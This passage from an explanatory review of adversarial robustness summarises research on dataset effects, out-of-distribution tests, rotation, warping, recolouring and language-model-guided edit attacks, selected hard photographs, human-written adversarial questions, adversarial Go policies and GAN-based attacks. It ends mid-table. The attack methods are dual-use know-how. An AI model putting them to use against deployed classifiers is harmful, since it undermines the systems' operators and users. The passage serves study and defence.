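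A change to a dataset can make it harder to classify but easier to defend. When Ding and colleagues reduced Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothing to outlines, accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

### Why an invertible change can destroy robustness

Ding and colleagues use a simple example to distinguish the best possible clean error from the robust error. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube [0, 1]^d, and the label depends only on whether the first pixel exceeds ½. The best classifier checks that pixel and is always right. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε succeeds only if the first pixel is within ε of ½, which is true for a fraction 2ε of inputs, or 6.3% when ε = 8/255.

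Now apply an invertible map T that rearranges the cube. It sends the inputs whose first pixel exceeds ½ to the half of the cube where the sum of all the pixels exceeds d/2, and it sends the rest to the other half. A classifier can undo T and check the first pixel as before, so the best possible clean error is still zero. But the attacker now changes the rearranged input, and can push all d pixels in the same direction. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this moves the sum by about 96, which is six times its standard deviation of 16. Nearly every input can therefore cross the boundary. The general lower bound on the robust error,

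1 − 1/(4dε²),

comes to 92% in this case.

Clean error depends only on which inputs have which label, which an invertible map preserves. Robust error also depends on how close inputs are to each other, which the map can change. Saturation, which pushes pixel values towards black or white, also changes these distances, but more mildly. At p = 16, pixels of 0.40 and 0.60 become 0.09 and 0.91, so a change of 8/255 covers 16% of the gap between them before saturation and only 4% after it. Saturation also shrinks the differences between pixel values near black and between those near white.

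Distance between classes does not fully explain robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues lowered the contrast of the original and the black-and-white MNIST digits until the classes were as far apart as in the version smoothed with s = 3. At this equal distance, robust accuracy was 94.6% for the original digits, 98.6% for the black-and-white ones and 91.3% for the smoothed ones. This result is consistent with the rounding defence, because the low-contrast black-and-white digits still have only two pixel values, 0.82 apart.

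They also ruled out volume as an explanation for the difference in robust accuracy. Fully saturated pictures lie at the corners of the cube of valid pixel values, so most of each ε-ball falls outside it. The part inside is about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times smaller than for the original CIFAR-10 pictures. But letting the attacks leave the valid range changed robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions by at most 0.3 points.

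Robust accuracy measured on CIFAR-10 therefore depends partly on the dataset itself. These experiments varied the data but kept the training method fixed, so they don't show whether changing the data would also change how different defences rank.

### Testing on new pictures and unfamiliar attacks

Ding and colleagues retrained their classifiers for each version of the data. A deployed classifier more often has to cope with new conditions without retraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested that case in *OODRobustBench* on 706 models, taking 187 from earlier work and training the rest themselves.

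They ran two kinds of test. In the first, they replaced the test pictures and kept the attack the model had trained against. The 23 kinds of shift included new pictures from CIFAR-10's own source, shrunken ImageNet photographs, artistic renderings, and pictures with added noise, blur, fog or compression. In the second, they kept the original test pictures and used six attacks the models had not trained against. Two used a larger ε or a different norm. Others shifted colours, bent the picture slightly, or stayed within a limit on a learned measure of visual similarity.

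Li and colleagues also fitted a straight line across the models, predicting robust accuracy in the new test from robust accuracy in the original one. Extending the line to a model with 100% robust accuracy on the original test gives a predicted ceiling:

| Original training | Mean drop, new pictures | Mean drop, unfamiliar attacks | Predicted ceiling, new pictures | Predicted ceiling, unfamiliar attacks |
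|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

The 42-point drop is partly due to stronger attacks. One of the unfamiliar attacks on the ℓ2 models could change every colour value by 8/255, an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, which is more than three times the limit used in training. Stronger attacks can't explain the drops for new pictures, because the attack and ε stayed the same. Some of those drops were much larger than the average. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the drop was 38 points for artistic renderings, 32 for lower contrast and 30 for fog.

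The most robust models lost the most percentage points of robust accuracy, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of diminishing returns, but the losses were about equal in proportion. In their table of CIFAR-10 models, the top model fell from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% across both kinds of test, and the bottom model fell from 43.3% to 25.0%, so each kept a little under 60% of its original robust accuracy.

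For most kinds of new picture, the original score predicted the new one very well, with an R² (the share of the variation between models that the straight line accounts for) above 0.9. R² was lower for artistic renderings, noise, fog and contrast. According to OODRobustBench's website, RobustBench had reported a similar trend earlier, but from only 39 models and three shifts. So a standard leaderboard overstates how robust a model will be on new pictures but mostly ranks the models correctly.

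Robust accuracy against small perturbations does not reliably predict robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The R² between the two stayed above 0.7 when only ε or the norm changed, and colour shifts were also fairly predictable. But for CIFAR-10 models trained under ℓ∞, R² was close to zero for the bending attack and for one of the two attacks based on visual similarity.

The ceilings are less certain than the drops because they depend on a linear trend continuing from about 71%, the best CIFAR-10 score under ℓ∞, to 100%. For some unfamiliar attacks, the scores barely followed a linear trend at all.

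Adversarial training can also make a classifier more dependent on its training data when nobody is attacking it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would explain, but this did not happen on corrupted ImageNet pictures, which keep the usual backgrounds. The paper concludes that these networks rely more on features that often appear with an object in the training data but are not part of it.

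### Errors on and off the data manifold

An attack could turn one realistic picture into another, such as the same letter at a different angle. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined whether ordinary attacks do this. They built a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Its data manifold is known exactly, because every picture comes from a choice of letter, typeface and transformation.

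Stutz and colleagues attacked test pictures with PGD at ε = 0.3, then searched the manifold for the point closest to each attacked picture. That point was almost always the original picture, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with two circles. The search varied the transformation but kept the letter and typeface fixed, so it could have missed a closer picture in another typeface. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they had to approximate the manifold from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours, and got a similar result.

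They then computed attacks that stay on the manifold. These change the latent code z, the vector of numbers from which a decoder, dec, produces the picture:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

Here ζ is the change to the code and η is its limit, also 0.3. The result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if y is still the most probable label. An ordinary attack adds what looks like random noise, but these attacks changed the content, for instance by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On-manifold examples were also much harder to find. Outside FONTS, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold with generative models, which can only produce approximations of the data they were trained on.

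Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000. As the training set grew, the error on ordinary test pictures and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks stayed about the same on normally trained networks and fell only with adversarial training. On FONTS, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

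Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data from the same source. This is close to true by definition, since such inputs could have appeared in the test set. But their rarity gives little protection against an attacker who can search for them.

The manifold in these experiments is also specific to a dataset. The region off it therefore includes both noisy copies of dataset pictures and recognisable pictures of kinds the dataset lacks, such as a graffiti letter A for FONTS. Ordinary attacks search only among the noisy copies.

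### Does more or broader data loosen the ties?

Adding pictures from the same source improves robust accuracy, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiably robust networks, reports that Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. By their scaling law, robust accuracy should level off at about 90%, and getting there would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

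Prach and Lampert offer a possible reason for the slow growth. The distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images, so each doubling of the training set reduces the distance by a similar small amount. The data distribution may also limit how much more data can help. In a small-scale experiment in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), certified accuracy levelled off below a ceiling that depended on that distribution.

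Adding generated images does little to change where the data comes from. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used up to 50 million generated images in its CIFAR-10 experiments, all from a generative model of CIFAR-10 itself. Li and colleagues compared extra real images with generated ones and found that the real ones had a clear advantage only against unfamiliar attacks.

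Broader data without adversarial training does not protect against small perturbations. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, learned from 400 million such pairs. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that its robust accuracy was 0% on ImageNet and five related datasets at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Salvatore and colleagues repeated on CLIP their experiment with random static, using captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" in place of classes. The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave a similar figure.

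In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models against larger attacks that used coloured masks, pasted objects, corruptions, colour changes and artistic renderings. The models had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data, or about 13 points over the whole range. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in model size for 12.5.

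Careful data selection seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. None of the attacks used gradients, so these results give little evidence of how the models would withstand an attacker who knows their parameters.

Combining broad data with adversarial training produced the clearest gain. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a version of CLIP from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. They compared it with ordinary CLIP models that were later adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. At the 4/255 limit, the DataComp-1B model had 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, against 42.5% for the best of the others, even though the others had trained on ImageNet. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual views.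 The DataComp-1B model scored 42.9% there, about 70% of its ImageNet score, while the other model scored 13.1%, about 30% of its own.

This is good evidence that broad data can loosen the tie to a single source. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the data, because the web-trained model was also larger and used higher-resolution pictures. A billion web images probably also include many unusual views and drawings, in which case the model's source now covers the new tests. The attacks were still small changes to existing pictures, with labels copied from the originals.

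Training on more varied attacks helps, within limits. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks coped with masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports a similar limit for systems that detect faked images of people. Training on several attacks improved resistance to an attack left out of training, but the benefit depended strongly on how closely the test data matched the training data. Some detectors also became less accurate on perturbations from other sources.

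## Which adversarial inputs come from large changes, selection or search?

An attacker who ignores the perturbation limit ε has many ways to find inputs that a model gets wrong, and several don't require a model that generates images from scratch. Attackers can heavily alter a photograph while keeping its subject, turn a familiar object to an odd angle, search existing photographs, or ask people to write difficult questions. The inputs farthest from existing data come from open-ended search, such as playing a game against the model.

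### Large changes that keep the subject

Most attacks on an existing picture fit one formula. Let T(x; w) be a transformation of picture x with settings w, and let W be the range of settings the attacker may use. The attacker then looks for

max over w ∈ W of L(f(T(x; w)), y)

In a small-perturbation attack, T adds w to the pixels, so w contains one number for every pixel value. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used only three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

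u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacks could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10.

As in the four-pixel example, shifting a picture by one pixel usually takes it far outside the ε-ball. After a shift to the right, each pixel takes the value of its left-hand neighbour, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is the largest difference between any two horizontal neighbours in the original. If a black stroke meets white paper anywhere, that difference is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Raising ε to 1 to include the shift would not help, because the ball would then contain every possible picture.

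Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three numbers. Their gradient attack started at a random setting and took 200 steps uphill on the loss. Their grid search tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks:

| Choice of rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
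|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attack using 200 gradient steps was about as effective as a single random guess, and ten random guesses were far more effective. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many separate low peaks. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there. MNIST had fewer peaks, but it also had large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction.

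Gradients work much better on pixels, where Mądry and colleagues' attacks reached nearly equal losses wherever they began. A grid search over pixels is impractical, because trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would take about 10⁹²⁵ trials, compared with 775 for rotations and shifts. The search over rotations and shifts also needs only the model's predictions, so an attacker can run it without knowing the model's parameters.

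Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the errors occurred because rotation can push the corners of a picture out of the frame. They added black borders to the pictures and retrained the networks, so that nothing was cut off. Grid search still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.6%.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. The best results, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, came from training on the worst of ten random transformations and then taking a majority vote over several transformed copies of each test picture. Adversarial training against small ℓ∞ perturbations gave 6.0% accuracy under grid search on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST, where ordinary training did better.

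### Warping, recolouring and editing

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move by its own amount. Each position p in the new picture takes its value from a point displaced by (Δu_p, Δv_p) in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the value is a weighted average of the four nearest. The attack minimises the sum of two terms. One falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen label, and the other penalises uneven movement:

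L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

Here q runs over the immediate neighbours of p. Shifting the whole picture moves every pixel by the same amount, so all the differences are zero and there is no penalty. The penalty is large when neighbouring pixels move by very different amounts.

For a 32 × 32 picture, this attack has 2,048 settings, far too many for a grid search, but gradient search does work here. The attack produced the chosen wrong label on 99.6% and 98.8% of attempts against two CIFAR-10 networks. One plausible reason is that a search is less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum with thousands of directions than with three, although the experiments did not test this.

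People could barely tell the warped pictures from the originals. Shown both for two seconds, they picked the warped one as more realistic 47% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Against two CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with PGD, warping succeeded on 49.2% and 31.6% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack, held to the usual limit ε on pixel changes, succeeded on 21.4% and 13.9%. The gap is hard to interpret because the warping attack penalised uneven movement but had no fixed limit comparable to ε.

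An attack can also change an object's colour, since an umbrella can be red or green and still be an umbrella. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) converted a photograph to grey and recoloured it with an existing colourisation network. That network accepts hints, which are small patches of specified colour. The attack uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label.

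To keep the result believable, the attack has to leave roads grey and grass green. The colourisation network gives a probability for each possible colour at each pixel, which shows where one colour is much more likely than the rest and where several are plausible. Bhattad and colleagues took 50 starting hints from the true colours of the regions where the network's predictions were most certain, so most of the change fell elsewhere. A ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, gave the recoloured pictures the chosen label 99.8% of the time. A related attack, which borrows fine texture from a photograph of the target class, succeeded at least 98% of the time. In side-by-side comparisons with the originals, people picked the recoloured pictures as the real ones 47% of the time and the retextured ones 43%.

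Without the hints, the attack shows which colours the classifier relies on. When Bhattad and colleagues altered the colourisation network itself, the network turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish. The image looked unnatural, but it suggests that the classifier had learned to associate blue surroundings with fish.

Both attacks survived JPEG compression better than pixel attacks did. The evidence on adversarial training is weaker, because Bhattad and colleagues computed the pictures against a ResNet-50 and then tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. Recoloured pictures produced the chosen label 12.5% of the time on that network and 14.1% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-152, so most of the attack's failures came from switching networks.

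The newest attack of this kind searches over sentences. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, gave a photograph and its label to a language model that can read images. The language model proposes three edits, one to the background, one to the weather and one to the material or colour of surfaces. A text-guided image editor carries them out. This does use a generative model, but only to alter a given photograph. The attacker sees nothing of the classifier except its confidence scores F_c, and rates each instruction p by

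J(p) = max over c ≠ y of F_c(x_p) − F_y(x_p)

where x_p is the edited picture. J is positive when some wrong label outscores the right one. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a bus 0.55 for "bus" and 0.30 for the runner-up, so J is −0.25. Adding fog changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.38, and J rises to −0.02. The attack then joins a second instruction to the first with "and", perhaps a snowy field as the background, and keeps it only if J rises again. The language model sees which instructions did best and worst before it proposes the next three.

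The attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs, depending on the classifier, with at most 100 queries per photograph. Successful attacks needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The two highest rates, 95.9% and 97.7%, were against the two adversarially trained networks in the test, both older designs. On Swin, a more modern classifier, the rate was 89.3%, while none of four earlier query-based attacks exceeded 24%. Most earlier methods of that kind keep to small perturbations, so the comparison partly reflects the new attack's greater freedom.

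Some of the instructions also worked on other photographs. Song, Go and Jung took the instructions that had worked for a class and applied them to 50 new photographs of that class, without further search. Averaged over eleven classifiers, between 42% and 44% of the edited pictures were misclassified. With instructions written without the guided search, the figure was 27% to 31%, so the search added 12 to 15 percentage points. That 27% to 31% probably includes photographs that the classifiers would have got wrong without editing.

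These success rates depend on a weak check of the true label, because the same language model that proposes the edits also checks whether they preserve the main object. If the edits change a bus's material, add fog and replace the background, most people may no longer call it a bus.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

An attacker can change the viewpoint of an image by starting from a 3D model instead of a photograph. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects that a driver might meet, such as a school bus and a traffic light. A graphics program turns each model into a picture. The attacker controls three settings for position and three for rotation, but does not change the object's shape or surface.

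They first confirmed that the classifier, Inception-v3, could recognise the objects in such pictures. It was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, slightly better than on ImageNet photographs. When they then chose positions and rotations at random, it was right in 3.09% of poses for the median object. Tipping an object by about 8 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could cause an error.

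The 3.09% comes from spreading poses evenly over all the settings. Half of these poses show a bus from below the horizontal or tipped over, and many place it far from the camera. Such views are rare on a road, although overturned buses exist. The paper also shows that the classifier misread some real photographs of objects in odd poses. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call the task of classifying an object in an arbitrary pose ill-posed.

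Random search produced one particular wrong label in 78% of trials for the median pair of object and label. Following the gradient from the best random pose raised this to 92%. The graphics program has no usable gradient, so the attack estimated one by changing each setting slightly up and down and comparing the losses. Gradients can therefore still help in a space with many peaks, once a broad search has found a good starting point.

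AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence. It also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the high transfer rate is little evidence of a specific shared weakness. The two models gave the same wrong label in only 10.1% of cases, which is more informative than the transfer rate.

Alcorn and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with pictures of the 30 objects in difficult poses. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise the training objects in most poses, but little of this carried over to other objects in the same classes.

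### Unmodified photographs that models get wrong

An attacker with enough photographs can select ones that a classifier gets wrong, without changing any of them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the ImageNet-A test set entirely by selection. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from sites where users label their own pictures, and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, since mistakes such as Persian cat for lynx would otherwise have dominated. Finally, graduate students picked out clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

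The dragonfly images were selected from 81,413 downloaded photographs. Filtering with classifiers left 8,925 (about 11%), though some of these were presumably mislabelled or unclear. Limiting repeats of the same confusion left 1,452, from which the students chose 80. The complete set has 7,500 photographs, and its makers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes. Adversarial training against small perturbations lowered the score slightly, to 1.68%. A ResNet-50 trained on 80% of the ImageNet-A photographs still got less than 2% of the rest right, so the errors have no single, easily learned cause. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy to 11.4%. The best model in the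 original tests, a transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2%.

The best current models have largely caught up with people. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, slightly above the estimate for people. That model learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos, with no special training on the 200 classes. The smallest model in the same family scored 62.4%, a gap of 30 points, compared with only 7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Researchers still use the set, for instance in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models. However, the best model misclassifies only about 550 of its photographs, and to find more, an attacker would have to filter a new collection against that model.

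Filtering against one model also biases every later comparison. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 10% of all photographs, and half of their errors are the same. On a test set made from A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on all photographs. A model's score therefore depends on both how many mistakes it makes and how closely they resemble those of the model used for filtering. ImageNet-A is hardest for ResNet-50 by construction, so part of the gain from switching to a different design may come from making different mistakes.

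### Questions written against a model

Selection can only find inputs that already exist, but people can also invent new ones to fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid workers to do this for natural language inference, where the model must decide whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

Each worker received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was correct but the model gave a different one. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. One passage described the assassination of a Mexican journalist. A worker wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither". The worker guessed that the model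 had not learned the phrase.

Other workers then checked every statement that seemed to have fooled the model. Across the whole project, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of statements, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 9.5% of all statements. Nearly half of the disagreements failed the check, usually because the writer's own answer was doubtful or wrong.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new statements and asked the workers to fool it. The confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. In the third round they added passages from news, fiction and other sources, and the error rate rose slightly to 8.6%.

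The test results show the bias from selecting against one model very clearly. BERT and RoBERTa were leading language models of 2018 and 2019, and RoBERTa was the stronger of the two. An asterisk marks the model that the workers were trying to fool in that round:

| Model and training data | Ordinary test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 91.3% | 0.0%* | 28.9% | 28.8% |
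| RoBERTa, same data | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, more data and round 1 | 92.8% | 68.7% | 19.3%* | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, more data and rounds 1 and 2 | 92.9% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4%* |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test contains only statements that it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. In rounds 2 and 3, the workers wrote against RoBERTa, and BERT scored higher despite being the weaker model. The targeted models did not score exactly zero in those rounds because the workers faced several copies of RoBERTa, chosen at random at each turn.

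The models also share a weakness, since BERT scored below the 33% expected from random guessing even on statements written to fool RoBERTa. Each new round of training improved results on the kinds of statement it contained but helped little on the next round. Training on rounds 1 and 2 raised RoBERTa's score on round 2 from 19.3% to 44.3%, while its score on round 3 stayed at about 20%.

### Evolved images that nobody recognises

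All the inputs so far have a right answer that people can give, but an attacker who needs only a confident response from the model can use images that have none. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts from random images, makes random changes to them, and measures the classifier's confidence in each label. Whenever a changed image scores higher for a label than the best one so far, it replaces that image. The algorithm works on all the labels at once, so an image with a low score for "guitar" can become the starting point for one with a high score for "piano".

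The results depend on how the algorithm represents an image. Changing pixels one by one produces images that look like static, while changing a small formula that computes colour from position produces regular patterns of stripes and curves. On ImageNet, median confidence was about 88% for the patterns and about 22% for the static, although confidence in the static images exceeded 99% for some labels. Gradient ascent on the pixels produced a third kind of unrecognisable image, which the classifier also labelled with near certainty.

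One explanation, from the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), is that a classifier divides the whole input space, including regions with no data, among its labels. Search can therefore move an image deep into the region for one label, where confidence is high, without bringing it any closer to real pictures of that class.

These images matter when no person looks at the input, as with the thief holding a stolen phone. The model should reject such an attacker's image, but a classifier that must always choose a label from a fixed list can't do so.

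### Legal moves in Go

In a board game, the model's input is a position, which the attacker can influence only by playing legal moves and waiting for the model's replies. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge the true label.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used this setting in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. They trained a second program purely to beat a fixed copy of it. When the attacking program looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program would use its own network. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

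The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It defeats KataGo mainly by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounding the ring of stones that KataGo has formed. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

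KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it mostly saw positions that arise when both sides play sensibly. A large ring around a living group rarely occurs in such games. The attacker reached such a position through legal moves, and no small change to a recorded position would have produced it.

Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In each case they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

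| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions that contain the ring | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence, which protected the program against the original attack. The second is the closest to adversarial training for images, since the defender repeatedly trains against the latest attacker. It also withstood the attackers it had trained against. The third used a transformer to test whether the convolutional design was at fault. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might lose track of a long ring. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness.

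Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring attack, so the defenders had learned to handle particular examples of it but not the general case. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to defences that generalise poorly and training that lacks variety. Go ought to favour a defender, because its rules are exact, practice games are unlimited and the program already plays far better than people.

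## How do generative models produce adversarial inputs from scratch?

KataGo's attacker could build new positions because the rules of Go specify every legal move. There are no such rules for which arrangements of pixels show a frog, so an attacker who wants entirely new pictures needs a model that has learned this from examples. A generative model turns random numbers into pictures that resemble its training data. The attacker has the model generate pictures of a particular class and searches for one that the classifier gets wrong.

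### Two kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator g turns a random latent code z into a picture. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. A class-conditional GAN also gives the generator a label y, so g(z, 7) should be a picture of a 7, and the handwriting should vary with z. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks on classifiers.

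A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, give a short account of how it learns to do so. Training mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so late versions are nearly pure noise. The network receives xₜ and learns to predict the noise n. Solving the equation for x₀ then gives an estimate of the clean picture. Suppose aₜ is 0.36, a pixel's true value is 0.80 and its noise is −0.50. The noisy value is 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the network predicts noise of −0.35, the estimate of the clean value is (0.08 + 0.8 × 0.35)/0.6 = 0.60. Because a single estimate is rough, the model removes only part of the noise, predicts again, and repeats until a clean picture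 remains. A label or written prompt, called a condition, can influence every prediction.

### Searching the codes of a GAN

Song and colleagues used a class-conditional GAN with an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to predict the labels of real and generated pictures. They trained one GAN each for MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled female or male. If a generator could produce every realistic picture of every class, an attacker could in principle list all the unrestricted adversarial examples by finding every code z and label y for which the target classifier gives the picture g(z, y) a label other than y. Real generators can't produce every realistic picture, and nobody can try every code, so the attack searches from random starting points.

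Suppose the attacker wants a 3 that classifier f reads as an 8. The attacker draws a random code z⁰ and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three terms are

L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − η, 0)

L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

L₀ falls as f becomes more confident that the picture shows an 8.

L₁ keeps the search near its starting point. Each of the m numbers in the code may move by up to η without penalty. If η is 0.1, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds nothing to the sum, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.15. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, the search might always arrive at the same picture for each class. Random starting points give varied pictures, and staying close to them preserves some of that variety.

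L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier c becomes more confident that the picture still shows a 3. This helps only if c does not share f's mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not test directly.

They explain the attack's success the same way Goodfellow and colleagues explained small perturbations, except that the tiny changes add up over the m numbers of the code instead of the pixels. The pixels may change a great deal as the picture moves from one plausible 3 to another.

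An optional extra adds a little noise to the generated picture:

g(z, y) + ε · tanh(τ)

Here τ holds one number per pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel value by more than ε. The search adjusts z and τ together. If the attacker replaced the generator with a numbered list of test images and kept z fixed, the search could adjust only the noise, and the method would become an ordinary small-perturbation attack.

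### What people saw in the generated pictures

Song and colleagues used the majority vote of their five paid workers as each picture's true label. The workers could also answer that a picture showed none of the classes. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

| Target classifier | Dataset images misclassified under small perturbations | Misclassified generated images with the intended label | The same, with added noise |
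|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified defence | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not reported |
| MNIST, second certified defence | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not reported |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
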